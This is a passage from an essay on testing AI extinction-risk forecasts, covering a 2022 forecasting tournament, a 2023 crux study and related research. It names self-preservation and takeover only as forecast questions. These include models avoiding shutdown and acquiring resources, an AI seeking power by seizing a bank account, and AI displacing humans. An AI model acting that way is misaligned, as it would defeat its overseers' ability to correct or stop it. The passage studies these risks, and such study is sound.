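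The weakness in this critique is that it also applies to low estimates. If no reference class, theory or record can support a 10% chance of extinction, none can support a chance of one in ten thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a 15% chance of doom is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling "techno-optimist", which implies a limit of about 0.015%. They were commenting on the label, not giving their own estimate, but that limit is a very fine distinction for people who think such numbers are guesses. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if the future is so uncertain.

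They argue on political grounds that governments shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants restrictions has to justify the high estimate. That may be a good rule for governments, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate. People who think AI companies are imposing a risk on everyone else will instead want the companies to prove that the risk is small.

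Another reader pointed out that we can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody will try to deflect them. AI risk has no such baseline, because people create the danger themselves and companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product. A 10% estimate therefore means little unless the forecaster also states what precautions they expect people to take.

### Sceptics with distant dates

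Sceptics also use long horizons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. Confirming this would take decades, but rapid change could prove it wrong much sooner. For example, the Wright brothers flew in 1903, about two months after the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years.

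The gradual view also implies something we can check now, that AI should do well on tests long before it changes most jobs. In their earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted a 96% forecast on Metaculus that AI would match humans on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science before 2040, but said that we can't even infer from exam results whether AI will replace workers. By 2026, AI is proving theorems fit for top journals, and it hasn't taken over most people's jobs. So far that fits their view, though it would also fit a rapid change that is only beginning.

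Economic growth is a more precise test. If AI's effects arrive gradually, US output per person shouldn't suddenly rise enough for MacAskill's side to win its bet with Moll and Ho. So far, it has risen far less than the bet requires.

Sceptics who expect AI research to slow down have done worse. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few critics in the literature that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, argues that chips are improving more slowly and that research is becoming less productive. Chip prices fell about as Cotra projected in 2020, but algorithms improved much faster than she assumed. Thorstad could still be right that each researcher achieves less than before, if companies have made up for it by spending more. He could also be right that growth will stop before AI is as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. But these bottlenecks haven't prevented very fast progress so far.

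### A catastrophe estimate with a deadline

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimates a more than 10% risk of extinction within a decade and judges current models to be low-risk. His estimate does have a deadline, 2036, which he chose himself, but survival until then would barely count against so low a probability.

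But the deadline lets people check whether Hubinger's later estimates are consistent with this one. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, then after five years without a catastrophe, the risk for the remaining five is 1 − √0.9 ≈ 5%. If Hubinger still put the risk by 2036 at 10% in 2031, something other than the passing of time must have raised the estimate, and people could ask what it was. The risk probably isn't spread evenly, since Hubinger thinks current models are fairly safe, so the estimate should fall more slowly at first.

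*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cannot be checked this way. Ten years without superintelligence would neither support nor weaken its claim. Hubinger's judgement about current models is easier to test than either forecast of extinction, because a major disaster caused by one of those models would be strong evidence against it.

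## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Unlike Hubinger, who picked 2036 himself, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament didn't choose their dates. The organisers asked everyone how likely human extinction was by 2030, 2050 and 2100, so the tournament can't show whether forecasters prefer distant dates. It is more relevant to the claim that distant forecasts can't be tested, because the same people also made forecasts that came due within three years. If those who did well on the short-term forecasts had agreed about extinction, we would have some reason to trust their view now.

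The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or long-run risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. That record came mostly from questions settled within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election.

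### Four stages of argument

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that each group had to consider the other's arguments. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Throughout the tournament, participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning.

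Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the rewards in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for people whose short-run forecasts proved accurate. They also paid cash prizes for persuasion, and teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations. A promise of $10 for being right about 2100 would not motivate anyone, so for extinction, participants gave their own beliefs without any payment for accuracy, then earned money by predicting what other participants would say.

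### An eightfold gap

The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. For each separate threat, "experts" means specialists in that threat.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2% | 12% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Asteroids or other natural causes lead to extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% |
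| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The groups agreed about natural causes, so the experts weren't simply exaggerating every danger. Natural disasters are also where forecasters have the best data.

The two groups disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than their risk estimates suggest. Experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. They differed more about its effects. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

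The format may have greatly influenced the risk figures. When Karger's experiment included examples of rare events, the public's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million. When the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the rarest one left. By the time of the interview, the institute had not tried this on the superforecasters or the experts, who are more used to thinking about small probabilities.

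Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and they wouldn't enjoy forecasting them.

### Why nobody changed their mind

In their private first-stage forecasts, the superforecasters gave extinction from AI a 0.5% chance and the AI experts gave it 6%. Four months later, these estimates had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash" and that news during the tournament could explain the drop in the experts' estimate.

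Some of the arguments were poor. Karger recalled that one expert relied on the numbers in a book by Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Participants also got tired. They had been forecasting for months by the time the superforecasters and experts met, and 51% of the experts eventually dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer an explanation close to the evasion claim. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when a check is less likely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

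This is better evidence of motive than anything in the ninety-five predictions, though it concerns a weaker kind of evasion, in which forecasters become less careful when somebody else sets a distant date. But an honest forecaster could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it is much more capable than people should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain this way, but people often assume that others think as they do, even when they have no fear of being checked. The distant date also protects the superforecasters, since nobody can check their 0.38% either.

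### Paying people to predict each other

The payments for extinction forecasts relied on reciprocal scoring, so forecasters could be paid without waiting until 2100. Suppose several teams must estimate the risk of extinction by that year, and each earns more the closer its estimate is to the others'. The teams can't communicate, so they need an obvious answer to converge on. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the obvious choice is the most accurate answer it can find.

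Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. They divided about 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group had no financial incentive, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what a set of superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first.

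Participants predicted the answers of both superforecasters and experts. Those who did this well gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. If skill at predicting others is a sign of good judgement about the world, this result supports the lower estimates.

But accurately predicting the experts' median may show only that someone knows the consensus. If the median is 3%, one participant might privately believe the risk is 20% but know the experts well enough to predict a median of 3%. Another might believe the risk is 3% and assume that everybody else does too. Both predictions would be exactly right, whether the true risk was 20% or one in a million.

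The second participant also shows how people with low estimates could predict others' views better without any special insight. People who assume that others share their views will predict well if their own estimates are near the median. Nobody can be more than a few percentage points below a median of 0.38% or 3%, but a person can easily be 20 or 50 points above it. People far from the median will therefore mostly have high estimates, and they will tend to predict others' views less well, whether or not AI is dangerous.

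The 2021 experiment doesn't rule this out. The superforecasters were good at the kind of question it used, so anyone who predicted their answers well would also be close to the truth. We don't know whether superforecasters are good at estimating the risk of extinction by 2100. Karger accepts that the choice of group matters, and says that someone paid to guess what a random New Yorker thinks about a complex topic might just answer 50%.

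The method would have failed on one of the tournament's own questions. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If the organisers had paid people to match that number, someone who said 50% would have lost money, even though AI reached gold level in July 2025.

### Thirty-eight answers

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

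| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. How much should this raise our trust in the experts? On the Olympiad question, they gave the outcome 8.6 / 2.3 ≈ 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the same ratio across all four rows gives

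2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65 to 1

in the experts' favour. That would be overwhelming if the four results were independent, but all of them depended on how quickly language models improved. If we count them as a single surprise, the evidence is only about 2 to 4 to 1.

It is also evidence about the speed of AI progress, which is only one part of an extinction forecast. The other parts include whether developers can control what they build and whether governments step in.

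The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts also expected more change in AI than the superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were more accurate.

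Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both were far more accurate than members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. Such rules are hard to beat when, as here, many of the questions are about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

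### Accuracy and fear of extinction

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants estimated the risk by 2100 much as the others did.

Superforecasters were no more accurate overall than the experts on these questions, and they were less accurate on AI. This undermines a popular argument for the low estimates, that superforecasters deserve more trust about extinction because they have the better track record. The results don't support the high estimates either, because accurate participants were no more worried than inaccurate ones.

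We should also expect a correlation near zero if the scores are mostly luck. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 different questions to reliably distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The tournament has 38 so far, several tied to the same trend in AI, and most people didn't answer every question.

To see how much luck can hide, suppose that only 20% of the variation in people's scores reflects skill, and that the true correlation between skill and worry about AI is 0.3 in either direction. Luck shrinks the correlation we can observe to

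0.3 × √0.20 ≈ 0.13.

With 169 people, chance alone produces a correlation between about -0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of samples, so a real and fairly important link would probably go unnoticed. The 20% is invented, but the true figure may well be low because the participants differed little in skill. The superforecasters had all qualified through earlier tournaments, and the organisers had screened the experts for their knowledge.

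More questions of the same kind might not help much, though. The institute compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found few short-run questions on which their median forecasts clearly differed, so the answers could give little basis for judging which group was more accurate. In 2024, before the scoring, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected a muddled result and that it was "completely wishful thinking" to hope that two years would be enough to show who was right.

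The tournament gives some support to the untestability claim, but only for the questions it asked. The organisers chose them to cover four kinds of threat, and few were likely to divide worried from unworried participants. The institute later ran a study to look for questions that would.

Some of the tournament's questions that resolve in 2030 may be easier to settle. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Leaving the verdict to one philosopher avoids a long argument about definitions, but it makes the answer depend on his judgement. The institute plans to compare accuracy on the questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, which will show whether forecasters' skill lasts over longer horizons.

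### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

There is very little evidence on whether anyone can forecast decades ahead. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that the data needed to check the precise ones may no longer exist. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few direct tests. It uses forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years that Philip Tetlock, who helps run the Forecasting Research Institute, collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

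The forecasters each estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power. The fifteen who had studied nuclear weapons professionally had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others, who were well-educated generalists. The specialists were also wrong less often when they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, 23% of the time compared with 45% for the generalists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

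The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Here the specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, so expertise made no difference. As forecasts got longer, errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues think the reason may be that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while the causes of secession and border wars are much less clear.

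Forecasts about AI probably involve both kinds of problem. The growth of computing power is partly an engineering question, but whether AI leads to catastrophe also depends on how companies and governments behave, which people have been worse at forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Their evidence on nuclear weapons rests on only three countries that changed nuclear status, and AI has changed much faster than weapons programmes or borders did.

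The 1997 group also estimated how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a question that resembles the extinction forecasts more closely.

| Within | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists' figures are fairly consistent with one another. A steady risk of 11% every 25 years compounds to 1 − 0.89⁴ ≈ 37% over a century, close to their 40%. For the others, 18% every 25 years compounds to about 55%, well above the 42% they gave. This check can be made without waiting until 2097, but it is rough because it uses group averages and the risk may not be steady.

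No nuclear war happened by 2022, so the specialists have the better scores. The two groups nearly agree in their 50-year and 100-year forecasts, so preferring the specialists' forecasts because of those scores would make little difference.

The specialists' lead on this question was also fragile. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73.

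## The search for questions that settle by 2030

Few of the short-run questions in the 2022 tournament separated people who were worried about AI from people who weren't. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together to look for cruxes that would, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions would settle by 2030. If the participants found none after weeks of searching, that would support the claim that AI risk forecasts are untestable.

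### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a version followed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were "sceptics" who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved these eleven.

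For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

They were forecasting human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Taken literally, this definition means nobody could confirm a collapse until the million years were up.

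The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but the sceptics' arguments seem to have contributed little to the fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, one of them from 60% to 30%, and three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously.

Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap, because each side could list most of the other's best arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

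### How much an answer is worth

To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each one's value of information. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks a certain crux has a 30% chance of coming true. They will raise their estimate to 35% if it does and lower it to 13.6% if it doesn't. The average of these two estimates, weighted by probability, has to equal the current one (0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 13.6% ≈ 20%), because someone whose later estimates averaged more than 20% should already have a higher estimate.

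The uncertainty in a probability x is its entropy,

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x),

which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The value of information is the present uncertainty minus the uncertainty that the person expects to have left after learning the answer:

H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀).

Here p is the present estimate, q is the chance that the crux comes true, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates after a yes and a no. In the example this gives

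0.722 − 0.3 × 0.934 − 0.7 × 0.574 ≈ 0.04 bits,

or about 6% of the initial uncertainty. An oracle who simply revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

The percentage is more useful than the number of bits for comparing the two groups, because someone who is nearly certain has little uncertainty to remove. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

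One sceptic ran into this constraint during the project. They guessed that events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They realised this meant their forecast was too low, and multiplied it by ten. Later they multiplied it by ten again, with "frankly very little in the way of logic", and finished at 0.0001%.

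### What each side wanted to know

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that participants spent about ten minutes on, and asked four more that got about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no.

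These were the sceptics' most informative questions among those that settle by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent with each other.

| By 2030 | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
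| The median of 20 top superforecasters gives at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| An AI decides or heavily influences a democratic election without any human telling it to | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million because it sought power, for example by taking over a bank account | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
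| The US and China belong to an international AI safety body that alignment organisations think understands existential risk | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.03% |

The concerned group's list was quite different, with several questions about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. One question is about METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

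| By 2030 | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of existential catastrophe has halved | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war with each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.04% |
| METR or a similar group concludes that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild" | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.35% |
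| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree that someone has solved it in principle | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.51% |

The METR question also mattered to the sceptics. They gave a yes only a 1% chance, but it would have raised their median estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The question was their second-best by share of uncertainty removed, at 0.90%.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that some convincing evidence had turned up, whatever it was. That is a sensible way to use the question, and on that reading, the concerned group saw about a one in five chance of very reassuring evidence by 2030. A fair criticism is that the question specifies no evidence, so it gives an outsider nothing to look for, unlike the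 questions about METR, wars and elections.

Some of the information is lost at the group level, because different people care about different questions. Learning the answer to only their own best question would remove 5.3% of the uncertainty for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. A crux of that quality might have a 20% chance of coming true, and lower a concerned person's forecast from 25% to 6% if it did or raise it to 30% if it didn't. These figures probably overstate the questions' value somewhat, because with 37 rough guesses per person, the highest score is likely to be partly a lucky error.

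### Why growth and capability milestones did badly

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. One asked whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and many thought 4% wouldn't be very surprising, since the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Another asked whether AI would, without human help, write review articles for good journals and build apps that reached Apple's top ten. A third asked whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release.

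Some milestones carried little information because both groups thought them likely. The concerned group put the chance that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code at 65%, and the sceptics put it at 70%.

But a surprising milestone can still barely change forecasters' estimates of the risk. Participants considered whether AI would solve either the Collatz conjecture (a famous puzzle about sequences of whole numbers), an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. The sceptics would put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group would be slightly less worried if it happened, putting the risk at 20% rather than 24%.

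Capability milestones did badly partly because the two groups already agreed about where capabilities were heading. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the cognitive side of more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about whether such an AI would develop goals that led it to kill people, and whether it could kill everyone if it did.

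One of the four longer-term questions asked whether world output would jump 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. This question was the most informative of all for the concerned group, removing 8.9% of its uncertainty.

Participants disagreed, though, about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that AI had become dangerously powerful, others that people had learned to control it. So MacAskill's side could win its bet on explosive US growth without bringing anyone closer to agreement about extinction.

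### When a good question widens the gap

An answer can tell someone a great deal and still leave two people further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is the amount by which two people's disagreement should shrink once they know the answer:

D(a, b) − rD(a₁, b₁) − (1 − r)D(a₀, b₀).

The two people's present estimates are a and b, their estimates after a yes are a₁ and b₁, and their estimates after a no are a₀ and b₀. D measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale by how much each person's expected score would improve if they adopted the other's estimate and the other was right. The two usually disagree about the chance of a yes, so r is a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds.

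The METR question had the highest median value of discrimination across the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The median pair was the sceptic "Blake" and the concerned participant "Yael".

| METR question | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
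| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise chance of a yes is 22.2%, so the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

about 1.0 point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues give the reduction as 1.2 points, because they took the 5.35% fall in the logarithmic measure and applied it to the 22.7-point gap. On either figure, one of the best questions that 22 people could find in eight weeks would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement in place.

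Blake and Yael would move closer together if the answer were no. If METR found these dangerous abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react, so the gap between them would grow by more than seven points. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, but thought a yes so unlikely that this reaction adds little to the expected result.

The number is also small for a mathematical reason. If Blake and Yael agreed on the chance of a yes, no question could be expected to narrow their gap. Each person's present estimate is already the average of the two they might hold later, so the average gap can't be smaller than the present one. The one-point reduction arises only because Yael thinks a yes is more likely than the compromise odds imply. At those odds, Yael will probably get better news than expected.

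A question can therefore close a gap only if two people disagree about the likely answer and learning it would move at least one of them much closer to the other. The study's questions usually failed one of these conditions. The concerned group gave mandatory testing of AI systems an 80% chance and the sceptics gave it 10%, but the answer would not have moved either group's median.

The question about alignment researchers was the concerned group's most informative one that settles by 2030, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said it wouldn't affect their estimates. In the middle pair, "Riley's" estimate was 30% and would fall to 15% after a yes or rise to 34% after a no, while "Claire's" would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought a no was more likely, so the expected gap between them grew from 30 points to about 33.

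Some pairs did better. "Riley" and a sceptic called "Flint" could expect the answer to the METR question to reduce their disagreement by 23%. Riley put the probability of a yes at 55%, and Flint put it at 1%.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer when the organisers asked about longer periods and a wider range of disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The figures are again separate medians, so the columns don't have to add up.

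| Severe harm from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Much of the disagreement about AI risk by 2100 therefore seems to be about timing. The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, though three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use powerful AI widely.

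Participants could choose any year as their horizon. An answer of 2450 gives more reason than 2045 to suspect that a forecaster chose a distant date to avoid verification. But Rosenberg and colleagues published the answers under aliases, so participants had little reason to do this.

The concerned group's date was 22 years away, well within the range where the ninety-five public predictions cluster. Eleven people are too few to prove much, but they gave a similar horizon with hardly any reputation at stake. That makes it slightly less likely that fear of being proved wrong caused the clustering in the public predictions.

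### Looking for better questions

The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. By 2030 participants will know the answers to nearly all of the questions, and several surprising answers together could shift their estimates much more than any one alone, or only slightly more if they all reflected the same underlying trend. The study didn't collect estimates conditional on combinations of answers, so we can't tell which would happen.

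The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional-trees project addresses this more directly. The institute asks AI experts for informative events on the way to a catastrophe and arranges them in a tree of conditional probabilities. For example, a yes to the METR question might lead to the question that would matter most in that world, and a no could lead to a different one. The 2023 organisers also considered cruxes that experts had suggested for this project.

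Language models can propose cruxes too. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and then wrote one crux that should settle within a 30-day window. A separate model identified when the crux settled. The study then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after, and used the size of the change to estimate the value of information.

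| Source of the crux | Average value in bits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the three strongest models did significantly better than random timing, and not by much. Their developers have since released more capable models, and scores on the test closely tracked general capability, so current models may do better. The hindsight figure isn't a realistic target, because the largest price movement in a month is often noise or a response to news that nobody could have foreseen.

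A question's wording greatly affected how much the market moved when the question was resolved. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one market asked whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the market moved by 0.135 bits when they did. DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after traders had already absorbed the news, and the market moved by 0.002 bits.

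In the same units, the 2023 value for the question about alignment researchers was about 0.021 bits for the median concerned participant, slightly more than the average for cruxes from the best model. The comparison is loose, because Dai and colleagues measured actual price changes within a month, while the participants predicted their own reactions over seven years. But the market questions had short horizons, and a typical crux still gave traders very little information about them, so a low value of information is not peculiar to forecasts about the end of the century.

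### Evasion, poor questions or different worldviews

A desire to avoid verification is a poor explanation for these results. The organisers, not the participants, chose 2100, and the participants spent weeks looking for earlier events that might prove them wrong. Concerned participants said in advance that a widely accepted solution to alignment would lower their risk estimate to about 2%. A sceptic who says that a particular METR finding would multiply their estimate by ten has also given critics something to check.

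Poor questions are part of the explanation. The organisers asked the METR question twice, with nearly the same wording. Concerned participants gave a median 40% chance of a yes when they spent ten minutes on it and 25% when they spent an hour. For the sceptics, the share of uncertainty the question removed rose from 0.05% to 0.90%.

Another repeated question concerned two AI disasters, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group said the disasters would raise its estimate of catastrophe to 37%. After an hour, it said they would lower the estimate to 17%, perhaps because such warnings would frighten governments into acting. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. If more thought can reverse the direction of an answer, the exact rankings of the questions don't mean much. Rosenberg and colleagues also found, by repeatedly resampling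 the eleven people in each group, that a few questions stayed near the top but much of the order below them was noise.

People may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI might picture a model holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures one that barely meets the criteria in a test. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong complained that one part of the METR question was much harder to meet than the rest, because models that run on specialised servers would need the equivalent of a team of engineers.

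Rosenberg and colleagues put more weight on differences in worldview. Sceptics tended to think that human extinction would require many unlikely events, while the concerned group thought the same of survival. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

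One reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Otherwise it could be special pleading for one favourite idea. Another reply suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory of why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can just point to the past. Both objections are fair, and the study can't answer them because it covered only AI. It measured the disagreement that the questions didn't account for, then looked for an explanation in what people had written.

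The short time until 2030 may explain as much as worldview does. In 2023, 2030 was less than a tenth of the way to 2100. The sceptics placed most of the danger after 2100, and the concerned group expected AI to take over around 2045. Neither view implies that 2030 will look very different from what the other side expects, so even honest people with excellent questions might not learn much by then.

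The participants may still learn more than they predicted. Concerned participants mostly said new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but within weeks three of them had lowered theirs because of the political response to AI.

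## Tests for dangerous capabilities as early indicators

The METR question was one of the few in the 2023 study that mattered to both sides. It may not resolve until the end of 2030, but by December 2026 evaluators had already published a good deal of relevant work.

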